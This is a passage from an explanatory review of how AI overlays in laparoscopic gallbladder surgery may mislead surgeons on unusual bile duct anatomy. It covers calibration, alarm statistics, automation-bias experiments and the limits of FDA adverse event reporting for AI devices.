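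Anatomical variants are probably harder to find this way than disease. An infection changes how the lung tissue looks, whereas an extra artery looks like any other artery. A network that redraws arteries well may redraw the extra one too, leaving no difference to detect. If it redraws small vessels badly, it will also flag ordinary patients. *AREPAS* describes the normal variability of fine structures in the lung as a major challenge for such methods.

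### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a range or set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) applies it to outlines by widening them. With 99 calibration patients, whom the developers keep out of training, the steps could be:

1. For each patient, find how many pixels the model's outline must grow to cover 95% of the true structure.
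2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest.
3. Widen every new patient's outline by that amount.

The general rule is to take the result at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration patients and α is the accepted error rate. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, the widened outline has at least a 90% chance of covering enough of the structure. This holds even for a poor model, but its outlines need more widening.

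The 90% is an average over all patients. If 1% have a variant, the method could succeed in 90.9% of typical patients and in none with the variant, and still reach 90% overall (0.99 × 0.909 + 0.01 × 0). Widening also doesn't help if the model never outlined the duct.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested a program that sorts skin lesions into seven types. Overall, the program's sets of possible answers included the right one as often as guaranteed, but they did so more often than that for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In a separate test on tissue slides, the guarantee failed on images from new hospitals until the team recalibrated with 1,000 of those images.

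Developers can instead calibrate separately for patients with the variant, if they have enough of them. *When accuracy hides risk* gives the minimum numbers. To be 90% sure that the error rate in a group is no more than 10%, developers need at least 22 calibration cases from that group, with no errors among them. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of getting all 22 right would be 0.9²², or just under 10%. A 5% limit takes 45 cases and a 1% limit takes 230. If 1% of people have the variant, developers would need to search about 23,000 patients to find 230 cases.

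Calibrating on very few cases can give false precision. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that calibrating Alzheimer's disease forecasts group by group could shrink the range for a rare subgroup to a fifth of the pooled width while missing the true values. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing which patients belong to which group. That could be useful for anatomical variants, because hospitals often don't record them.

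*When accuracy hides risk* also tested calibration on 300 videos of gallbladder surgery. In 238 of them, a majority of a three-expert panel had judged the critical view of safety inadequate. The team set its model to approve at most about 10% of inadequate views, and it approved 25 of the 238 (10.5%). But in 39 of the 238, one of the three experts had accepted the view, and the model approved eight of those 39 (21%). In five of the eight, most of the experts had not been satisfied that two and only two structures entered the gallbladder.

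A stricter threshold that protected the disputed videos as a separate group reduced false approvals from eight to two, but the model then confirmed only 10% of adequate views in time, down from 35%. A disputed video doesn't necessarily show unusual anatomy, but protecting patients with a rare variant would involve the same trade-off. That threshold would also be harder to calibrate, since the team had 135 disputed videos and would have fewer examples of a rare variant.

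### Tests on poor images

Most tests of robustness on surgical video change the quality of the image. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SegSTRONG-C*, describe a competition in which a robot repeated the same movements under different conditions. The entrants had to outline the robot's tools after training only on clean video. A standard network, U-Net, had these scores:

| Condition | Dice |
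|---|---|
| Clean | 0.94 |
| Changed background | 0.86 |
| Blood | 0.71 |
| Smoke | 0.66 |
| Low light | 0.58 |

The winning entries averaged 0.94 across images with blood, smoke or low light. Networks can therefore perform well on poor images if their developers know what to prepare for. The competition did not test how well they perform on unusual anatomy, because entrants only had to outline tools.

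In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026) built a monitor that checks another network's outlines of surgical instruments. It uses 22 measurements, including confidence, the outline's shape, its change since the previous frame and image blur. On artificially degraded frames, the monitor separated failed outlines from good ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.59 for the network's own uncertainty. All the test frames came from three operations, so the result may not hold more widely.

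The team set the monitor's alarm to miss 10% of failures overall, but it missed 50.5% of failures on the most mildly degraded frames. Setting a separate threshold for each level of degradation reduced this to about 9%, but false alarms on good outlines at the mildest level rose from 13% to 59%. Failures caused by an unusual duct on clear video might be even harder to detect, because measurements of image quality would not reveal them.

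### Tests on different anatomy

Vijesh, Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Metrics*, trained networks to outline hearts with birth defects, then tested them on 110 CT scans from another collection. The Dice score of the network that did best on data like its training set fell from 0.77 to 0.51 on the new scans, while another design scored 0.67 on them. The new collection came from a different hospital and scanner and had a different mix of defects, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to anatomy. The study didn't test whether any warning signal would have caught the failures.

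Möller and colleagues directly tested vertebra naming on unusual anatomy, with good results. Their system, VERIDAH, misnamed a vertebra in only about three of the 365 CT test patients, so it can't have raised many false alarms. But the researchers knew which variants to look for and had examples to train on. A stray bile duct is much rarer than those variants, and fat may hide it.

### How many alarms would be right

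Suppose a detector looks for a variant that 1% of patients have. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it raises an alarm in 90% of patients with the variant. Its specificity is 95%, so it stays silent in 95% of patients without it. Nobody has measured these rates for a bile duct variant on surgical video, but they would be good results. In 10,000 patients, the detector would produce:

| | Variant | No variant | Total |
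|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be right. The false alarm rate is low, but there are 99 times as many patients without the variant as with it. For half the alarms to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.1%. With the original detector, 58% of alarms would be right for a variant as common as the double cystic artery (7.18%). For unusual vertebra counts, which occur in around 10% of patients, a program with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right in about 91% of its alarms.

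A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would get about six alarms for the 1% variant, five of them false. Cosma and colleagues list alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after too many false ones, among the problems that live systems must guard against. Six alarms a year may be tolerable for one variant, but a system that checked for ten equally rare variants could raise about 60. These figures are for one decision per patient, and a system that decided on every frame would have thousands of chances to raise a false alarm in a single operation.

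Whether a 15% success rate is acceptable depends on what the surgeon has to do after an alarm. The detector raises 6.5 alarms for each variant it finds. If the surgeon responds by pausing for one minute to look at the gallbladder from both sides, each variant found adds 6.5 minutes of operating time. That short delay is worthwhile if it sometimes prevents a bile duct injury. If the response is a 15-minute X-ray, each variant found adds nearly 100 minutes, plus the risks of the X-rays themselves. Switching to open surgery after every alarm would be indefensible because most alarms are false.

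A second look helps only if it gives the surgeon new information. Turning the gallbladder over or clearing more fat may reveal a duct, while looking longer at the same covered tissue probably won't.

If the detector gives no warning, the probability of the variant falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But ten patients with the variant would get no warning, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, could lead a surgeon to take the lack of a warning as proof that the anatomy is normal.

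### Independent imaging

A surgeon can also look for variants without relying on the guidance model. A preoperative MRI scan can show the course of the bile ducts. If a radiologist reports a right posterior duct that joins near the cystic duct, the surgeon knows to look for it, even if the video model has no label for it. Most patients would need the MRI as an extra test, because surgeons usually plan gallbladder removal from an ultrasound scan, which shows gallstones well but doesn't reliably show small ducts.

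Someone also has to check the scan for variants, and Möller's team notes that radiologists' reports rarely describe the junction between the thoracic and lumbar spine. In spine surgery, the independent check is to count the vertebrae on a whole-spine scan, but counting can be wrong. Schwing and colleagues cite a study of 1,242 CT scans in which naming the vertebrae at this junction by their shape matched the nerve anatomy in every case, while rules based on counting or on ribs matched it in 92.6–97.2%.

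During gallbladder surgery, a cholangiogram can show the inside of ducts that fat hides from the camera. *Using neural networks to autonomously assess adequacy in intraoperative cholangiograms* lists what the surgeon should check on the X-ray:

- dye flows into the small intestine
- the lower part of the common bile duct fills
- all three main hepatic ducts fill
- no gaps in the dye suggest a stone
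- the spiral folds of the cystic duct are visible

The surgeon injects the dye through a small cut in what appears to be the cystic duct, and the spiral folds help confirm that this is the right duct. If it is the main bile duct instead, the cut has already injured it, though less severely than dividing it would.

Australian surgeons use cholangiograms in over 80% of gallbladder removals, compared with 20–30% internationally. Studies haven't shown that the X-ray lowers the rate of bile duct injury, but it can reveal an injury early enough for prompt treatment. AI that reads the X-ray could have the same problem with unusual anatomy. The better of the two networks in the cholangiogram study had F1 scores above 0.7 for the main bile duct, cystic duct and left hepatic duct, but only 0.5–0.6 for the right hepatic ducts, which include the right posterior duct. A surgeon or radiologist should therefore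 still check the image.

Fluorescence imaging doesn't require cutting into a duct, and the surgeon can repeat it as the dissection proceeds. It can reveal an unusual duct even if no training image contained one like it, but it doesn't identify which duct is glowing, and a dark area may still contain a duct.

An independent check is most useful when it fails in different patients from the model. If a model missed 10% of variants and a second check missed 20%, the two together would miss 2% if their failures were unrelated. Severe inflammation can obscure both the video and the fluorescence, so the combined miss rate would probably be higher for those patients. An MRI scan taken before the operation doesn't depend on what the camera can see, so it complements the video model better than fluorescence does when inflammation is severe.

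## Why surgeons may follow a wrong display

Surgeons learn what to expect from the patients they have operated on, much as models learn from training data. A surgeon who has removed hundreds of gallbladders expects the tube leading out of the gallbladder to be the cystic duct, and it nearly always is. When an overlay mislabels an aberrant duct, the label may match what the surgeon already believes.

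### The surgeon's own expectation

Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) examined 252 major bile duct injuries using operation notes, X-rays and 22 unedited videos. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, they report that a visual illusion was the primary cause of 97% of the injuries, and that they found faulty technical skill in only 3%.

In 61% of the injuries, the surgeon made the classic error of mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cutting it. In these cases, the neck of the gallbladder was stuck to the main duct and hid the real cystic duct. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder, the main duct seemed to run straight into it. Clearing away tissue strengthened the illusion, because the freed duct moved with the gallbladder, as a cystic duct would. Across all types of injury, 75% of the surgeons finished the operation without suspecting that anything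 was wrong.

The 97% figure depends partly on how the team defined misperception. They counted injuries in which the surgeon had cut one duct believing it was another, or had damaged an unseen duct believing it was a safe distance away. Every patient in the series had an injury, so the analysis can't show how often surgeons encounter the same illusion and recognize it.

When fat or blood covers part of a structure, the brain fills in the rest from memory. Way and colleagues quote the psychologist James Reason, who wrote that perceptions tend to err "in the direction of the familiar and the expected". A model's learned prior biases its output in the same direction.

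A firm belief also affected how surgeons read other evidence. The team reviewed 60 cholangiograms that surgeons had taken routinely. The injury was visible on 43 of them, but the surgeons interpreted only nine correctly. In 28, they overlooked the significance of ducts that had not filled with dye, or of a narrowing where the catheter entered. In the other six, they thought the cholangiogram was normal, although the catheter was in the right hepatic duct. When surgeons took a cholangiogram because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. Suspected injuries may have been easier to see, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

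Stewart and Way, in *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, looked at how much contrary evidence it took to change a surgeon's mind. In 280 injuries, they compared the number of abnormalities that the surgeon noted with the chance that the surgeon recognised the injury during the operation:

| Abnormalities noted | Injuries recognised |
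|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 4 | 82% |

They conclude that it took three abnormalities to overcome the original belief. The table may exaggerate this, since surgeons who had found an injury could recognise more of the warning signs in hindsight when they wrote their notes. Still, many surgeons explained away a strong clue. In 24% of the cases in which they noted an extra duct, they classified it as "accessory".

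Most of the injuries that Way and colleagues studied required only a gallbladder stuck in an awkward place, not an anatomical variant. Variants matter more in the 10% of cases that involved the right hepatic duct or one of its branches. In 64% of those cases, the surgeon had mistaken that duct for the cystic duct. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury* (Babel, Sakpal and colleagues, 2009) describes three patients whose surgeons injured a stray right duct. One surgeon mistook the stray duct for the cystic duct and cut into it to inject dye for a cholangiogram.

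Babel and colleagues estimate that 4.8–8.4% of people have a stray right posterior duct. The rate for stray right ducts in surgeons' records is only 1%, probably because imaging reveals ducts that surgeons never expose.

### Shared errors

An overlay helps most if it is right when the surgeon is wrong. But the surgeon and the model use the same video, so fat that covers a duct hides it from both. The surgeon's past cases and the model's training images also show mostly typical anatomy. Surgeons labelled those images, and sometimes had to infer where a covered duct ran. So surgeons and models probably often fail on the same patients, though nobody seems to have measured how often.

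An example with invented numbers shows how an overlay can fail to help patients with a variant. Suppose that surgeons without an overlay miss the variant in 10% of these patients. With an overlay, they miss it in 3% of patients when the overlay is right and in 40% when it is wrong. If the overlay is right in 80% of these patients, the total is:

0.80 × 3% + 0.20 × 40% = 2.4% + 8.0% = 10.4%

The harm to a fifth of the patients cancels the benefit to the rest. The overlay would have to be right in just over 81% of patients with the variant to break even. If it were right in 95%, surgeons would miss only about 4.9%. A system could therefore help patients whose anatomy it handles well and do nothing for those with a variant.

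This calculation assumes that the overlay's errors are unrelated to the surgeon's. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the variant, surgeons alone would miss it in 100, and the overlay is wrong in 200. If the errors are unrelated, the overlay is right in 80 of the 100 cases surgeons would miss, so it could prevent those misses. In the worst case, the overlay is wrong in all 100 and can't prevent any of them. If it also misleads surgeons in 20 of the other 100 patients for whom it is wrong, misses rise from 100 to 120.

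Agreement between the surgeon and the overlay is also less reassuring when they tend to make the same errors. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 2% of patients and both are right in 72%. Assuming that two wrong answers always match, the chance that they are wrong when they agree is 2/74, or 2.7%. If their errors overlap completely, both are wrong in 10% of patients and both are right in 80%, so that chance rises to 10/90, or 11%. The surgeon started with a 10% risk of error, so the overlay's agreement gives no reason for more confidence, but the surgeon may still feel much more certain.

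### Tests on surgeons

Two Japanese experiments show that surgeons respond to overlays, but neither is described as including deliberately wrong guidance. In the Oita experiment, four beginners and four certified surgeons each watched 20 clips and drew the ducts on them. They then saw each clip with the overlay and could change their drawings. According to *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks*, evaluators judged 30 of the 43 changes to be safer and one to be more dangerous, and thought the other 12 would not affect the first cut.

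The surgeons' drawings were rated safer after they saw the overlay, even though the system's overlap scores were low for both ducts. This is partly because the evaluators counted a change as safer if the surgeon moved the main duct's outline towards the gallbladder, which would lead the surgeon to start cutting further from the duct. An overlay that always drew the duct too close to the gallbladder could have earned the same rating. The result shows that the surgeons became more cautious, but not that they became more accurate. The study also had no comparison group that watched the clips a second time without the overlay.

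In the alert-zone pilot at Keio University, Sonoda and colleagues split ten trainees into two groups, and each group saw the overlay on the five operations that the other group saw without it. That gave 50 answers in each condition. With the overlay, the trainees improved from 58% to 90% in judging incision points and from 70% to 92% in identifying the contour of the gallbladder's surface.

The correct answer depended on the same guideline landmarks that the overlay marks, so the overlay nearly showed trainees the answer. The large gain is good evidence that trainees follow a coloured zone. If they would follow a misplaced zone just as readily, they would choose unsafe incision points. The trainees gave five wrong answers with the overlay on, and the paper doesn't report whether the overlay caused them.

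### What surgeons overlook

An overlay can also cause harm when everything it shows is correct, by drawing attention away from what it leaves out. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something plainly visible while concentrating on something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews four experiments on overlays in surgery.

In the first, by Dixon and colleagues, 32 surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope to a target in a model cadaver. Some had an ordinary view, and others had an overlay outlining structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The team had hidden two surprises in the cadaver: a loose screw, and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus. The overlay group steered more accurately but noticed much less:

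| Experiment | Unexpected item | Noticed without overlay | Noticed with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, first study | Screw | 7 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon, first study | Optic nerve | 7 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
| Dixon, second study | Screw | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Dixon, second study | Optic nerve | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Marcus | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Swab | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |
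| Hughes-Hallett | Suture | 22 of 24 | 44 of 49 |

The misplaced nerve is the closest any of these experiments came to unusual anatomy. All seven people who noticed it were in the group without the overlay. If the overlay had made no difference, the chance of that would be about 0.6%. In the second Dixon study, the nerve was less conspicuous and hardly anyone in either group noticed it, which weakens the finding.

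In the study by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, overlays had no effect. The participants only watched a video, while those in the Dixon studies also had to handle the navigation equipment. Hughes-Hallett's team suggests that this extra work, rather than the overlay, was the distraction, and its own results support that. Among participants who had to count instrument movements, 3 of 39 noticed the swab, compared with 16 of 34 who had no task. Surgeons always have a task during a live operation, so they could be distracted in the same way.

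Hults and colleagues note that the studies were small and that a second hidden item no longer surprises someone who has spotted the first. They do not report using deliberately wrong guidance in any of the four experiments. The studies therefore provide evidence about what surgeons miss outside an overlay, but not about whether they would believe a wrong one.

### Wrong advice in other specialties

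Researchers have tested wrong advice directly on doctors who read medical images. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. As *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

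| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine. They were still wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, so the drop in accuracy includes both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of useful help. A comparison between wrong advice and no advice would probably show a smaller drop.

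A newer experiment in Milan used more plausible errors. Filippo Pesapane's team shifted 30% of an AI's real ratings of 200 mammograms by one category without telling the six radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%).

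Doctors can also make mistakes when a system misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI failed to flag a cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers. In gallbladder surgery, the equivalent would be an overlay that colours the expected ducts but leaves an unusual duct unmarked.

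In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used an AI's genuine mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimates. The team counted an answer as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone agreed with a wrong AI estimate. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone agreed with a correct AI estimate.

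The 7% rate is low compared with the mammography results, but its denominator includes images on which the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. However, experts asked the same difficult question twice would sometimes change their answer without any AI, so the advice may not have caused all 38 errors.

The AI did reduce the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. An AI can therefore improve estimates on average and still cause more harmful than helpful reversals at the treatment threshold. A 10-second limit didn't make these harmful reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without the limit. That difference is uncertain because there were only 19 reversals in each condition.

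### Doctors who underuse AI

Some evidence suggests that doctors may instead give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. On average, the predictions did not make them more accurate. The researchers concluded that the radiologists underweighted the AI's information relative to their own. The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, the same mistake that makes agreement too reassuring in the example above.

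The pathologists were reluctant to change their minds too. They crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates. Rosbach and colleagues model the final answer as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

In their data, w was about 0.44, so the experts gave slightly more weight to their own estimates than to the AI's. If an expert's own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, the final estimate would be about 29%. The expert would have moved less than halfway towards the AI's estimate but still crossed the 25% threshold.

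Doctors often can't tell which of an AI's suggestions are good, so they may underuse it when it is right and over-rely on it when it is wrong. In the example of patients with a variant, suppose the surgeon responds only half as strongly to the overlay. A correct overlay then reduces the miss rate from 10% to 6.5% instead of 3%, and a wrong one raises it to 25% instead of 40%. The overall miss rate is 10.2%, almost the same as before. General scepticism reduces both the benefit and the harm, so surgeons would need to become more sceptical specifically when the overlay is wrong.

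A surgeon who has already misread the anatomy may underuse the overlay when it is most needed. The misread cholangiograms show that surgeons can dismiss correct evidence of an injury. The surgeon might also dismiss an overlay that correctly marked the main bile duct, but would find it easy to accept one that repeated the mistake.

### From reading images to operating

It is hard to say whether surgeons would follow wrong guidance more or less often than radiologists do. A surgeon can move the camera, pull the tissue aside or dissect further, while a radiologist usually has a fixed set of images. A wrong label may also flicker or slide across the tissue as the camera moves, which would give the surgeon a reason to doubt it.

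An overlay lies on top of the tissue and can cover the evidence that it is wrong. Surgeons also have to interpret it while operating, and Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied on AI more under time pressure. Keyhole surgeons have also lost much of their sense of touch. Way and colleagues consider this the most important reason that the main-duct illusion is more common in keyhole surgery than it was in open surgery.

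The error rates in the mammography experiments were also unrealistically high. In both the Dratsch and Pesapane experiments, about 30% of the advice in the test was wrong. A commercial system should make fewer mistakes, which would harm fewer patients but might make each mistake more convincing. If an overlay is right in 99% of patients, a surgeon has a 61% chance of seeing no errors in the first 50 operations, and may have stopped checking by then.

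The safest conclusion to apply to surgery is that expert doctors sometimes abandon a correct judgment because of a machine, and that experience reduces the problem without removing it. The percentages can't be applied in the same way. The 40% miss rate in the worked example is close to Pesapane's 36.1%, but nobody has measured the equivalent rate in surgery. Cosma and colleagues note that live studies of gallbladder systems report surgeons' overrides inconsistently, so those studies don't provide it either.

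Research on ultrasound has a similar gap. Like surgeons, sonographers interpret a moving image while controlling the instrument. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no experiment that deliberately gave sonographers wrong suggestions during live scanning.

### Training

Way and colleagues report that in other high-risk occupations, extra training has had disappointing and short-lived effects on errors of this kind, which arise from ordinary human perception. They are more hopeful about teaching people what specific warning signs mean. For surgeons using an overlay, that could include practising on recorded operations in which some labels are wrong.

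A general warning is probably not enough to stop surgeons from following a wrong display. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tried to change radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read mammograms, but this had little effect on how far they followed wrong suggestions.

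Experience helps somewhat. In the Milan experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered ratings and the most experienced followed 30.0%. But each group had only two radiologists, so one unusually cautious person could account for the difference.

Way and colleagues thought technology was more likely to help than training, and called for a simpler method than X-rays or ultrasound for locating the ducts during surgery. Video overlays are simpler to use, but they don't locate a duct that is hidden.

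### Delayed display

Another option is to show the guidance only after the surgeon has made a judgment, for example by requiring the surgeon to name each duct before the overlay appears. The Milan experiment tested this order with mammograms and found almost no benefit. When the radiologists read the mammogram before seeing the AI's rating, they changed a correct answer to match an altered rating in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), only four fewer than when the AI's rating came first.

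The Oita surgeons also made their own drawings before seeing the overlay, and only one of the changes they made afterward was for the worse. But we can't tell from the experiment whether delaying the overlay protected them, because no errors were deliberately added to it.

Committing to a wrong answer could even be harmful. A surgeon who has just said that the main bile duct is the cystic duct may find it harder to accept a correct overlay. Still, one clear advantage of delaying the overlay is that the system can record both answers, so a hospital can find out how often its surgeons and its software disagree.

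### Showing uncertainty

A display could fade labels that have low confidence. The Oita system varies the transparency of its coloured tiles with the model's confidence, using the formula 0.75 × confidence + 0.25. If a higher value means a more solid tile, a label with 40% confidence appears at 0.55 of full strength, while a stray duct that the model labels "cystic duct" with 97% confidence appears at 0.98, almost completely solid. Fading helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, because a solid colour could make a confident mistake more persuasive.

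Explanations have had mixed results. In a third round of the Milan experiment, the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. They followed the altered rating in 17.8% of readings when it came first, about half the previous rate. The radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues varied how much explanation radiologists received and found that explanations did little to protect them from wrong suggestions. The pathologists in Rosbach's study could see which cells the AI had detected and still followed some of its mistakes.

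A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look for the problem behind a mammogram rating. It would probably add less to a surgical overlay, which already marks a location. A dashed line for ducts whose course the model has only inferred would probably be more useful.

Colour also needs more thought. The Keio system's alert zone is green, which many people associate with permission to proceed. *Enhanced Surgeons* notes that most research on overlays for keyhole surgery has focused on placing them accurately, and that studies of their clinical effects offer little guidance on how best to design them.

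### A hide button

A button that hides the overlay lets the surgeon see the bare tissue. The closest test of this is a study by Marcus and colleagues, in which 50 medical students and junior doctors searched for an aneurysm in a model head. Nine of the ten with no guidance noticed an unexpected surgical clip, compared with two of the ten who had a solid overlay that was always on. Four of ten noticed it with a partly transparent overlay that appeared on demand, and four of ten with guidance on a separate screen, so neither change solved the problem. With groups this small, the difference between two and four could easily be chance.

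The button's main weakness is that the surgeon has to think of pressing it. Most surgeons in the bile duct injury series never suspected a problem, so they would have had no reason to hide an overlay that matched what they thought they saw. The software could instead hide the overlay automatically when the surgeon pauses to check the critical view of safety, and restore it only after the surgeon has counted the structures entering the gallbladder. The surgeon would then count without seeing the labels, but would still remember them. None of these experiments tested hiding the overlay automatically.

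## What adverse event databases record about AI devices

If a surgeon follows a wrong display and injures a patient, an adverse event report may be the only public record. In the United States, these reports go into MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems. MAUDE holds many reports about AI devices, but they can't be used to calculate how often the devices fail, and they provide little evidence on whether failures are more common in patients with unusual anatomy.

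### From the operating room to the database

If an overlay labels a stray bile duct "cystic duct" and the surgeon cuts it, nobody will file a report unless someone connects the injury with the overlay. Three-quarters of the surgeons in Way's series of bile duct injuries finished the operation without suspecting a problem. The patient might go to a different hospital a week later, where nobody knows what software the first surgeon used. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) lists failure to make this connection among the reasons for poor reporting of device problems, along with not knowing how to report and a general culture of not reporting.

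According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), reporting is mandatory for manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals, and voluntary for surgeons and patients. A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, so they don't have to report a case where the software mislabels anatomy and the surgeon notices and ignores the label.

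User error doesn't exempt an event from reporting, because the regulation lists it with faulty design and misleading labelling as a possible factor in reportable events. But the manufacturer usually decides how to describe what happened. In an earlier analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, filed between January 2015 and October 2021, manufacturers wrote 241, hospitals and other facilities wrote 11, and voluntary reporters wrote 14.

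A report contains coded fields, such as the type of event and the kind of device problem, and a free-text account. The FDA removes trade secrets before publishing it. The agency warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame.

Some reports cover many incidents at once. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a *BMJ* study of these summary reports. The FDA said it had ended them in 2019 but continued to allow them through unpublished exemptions. In 38% of the reports, the manufacturer had chosen "insufficient information" as the device problem. Another 11% were wrongly recorded as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. The study covered medical devices in general, so it doesn't show how common the practice is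 for AI devices.

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to replace MAUDE with it by the end of May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a trade guide from June, describes AEMS as MAUDE's replacement. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. According to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, it also has tools for sorting reports and drawing graphs, but manufacturers' reporting duties are unchanged. Real-time publication will help people find reports sooner, but the reports will still lack any details the reporter left out.

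### What 943 reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. Most of the reports concern two non-surgical products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a home blood glucose monitor (275).

The paper states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, in which the four largest device types account for 776 reports, or 82%. Four individual devices shouldn't be able to exceed that share. By either figure, the reports are heavily concentrated.

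Surgical guidance hardly appears in the table. It includes two FDA product codes for stereotaxic instruments, the category that covers many surgical navigation systems. Together they have eight reports, six of malfunctions and two of injuries. That is far too few to reveal a pattern in patients with a rare anatomical variant, even if every report described the patient's anatomy.

Many of the reports also lack basic facts:

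| Information | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The second figure for AI devices is 65%, not 73%, according to the counts in the paper's text.) Someone investigating a guidance system would want to know whether its failures came from one hospital or began after a software update, but they can't tell from reports without a location or a date.

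About 91% of the reports have the event type "malfunction", compared with 77% for devices without AI. Another 9% are injuries, and two reports are deaths. These labels are unreliable. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and neither account gave a reason to blame it. In one of the injury reports, heart software had wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

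Malfunction counts can also be misleading. Many of the 231 malfunction reports on the glucose monitor describe user errors, such as using expired test strips. A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but both describe emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff, a failure that could have been fatal in other circumstances.

### When a wrong output isn't a malfunction

Babic and colleagues argue that the idea of a malfunction fits AI badly, because many AI devices give probabilities. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient doesn't have it, that one case can't show whether the device malfunctioned, because even if the device works perfectly, about 20% of patients given that estimate won't have the disease.

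If a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 have it, the group's results show that its probabilities are badly wrong. But each adverse event report describes a single case, so nobody filing one would see the pattern. Nor would they see that a device performs poorly on rare conditions, which Babic's team lists among the known problems that the FDA's malfunction categories don't capture well.

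The argument is weaker for surgical guidance than for a risk score. An overlay that colours a stray duct as the cystic duct gives a definite label for one patient, and a surgeon can show that the label is wrong. But the manufacturer may not call the error a malfunction. If its specification allows for errors in 5% of patients, a wrong label in one patient is consistent with the device performing as intended.

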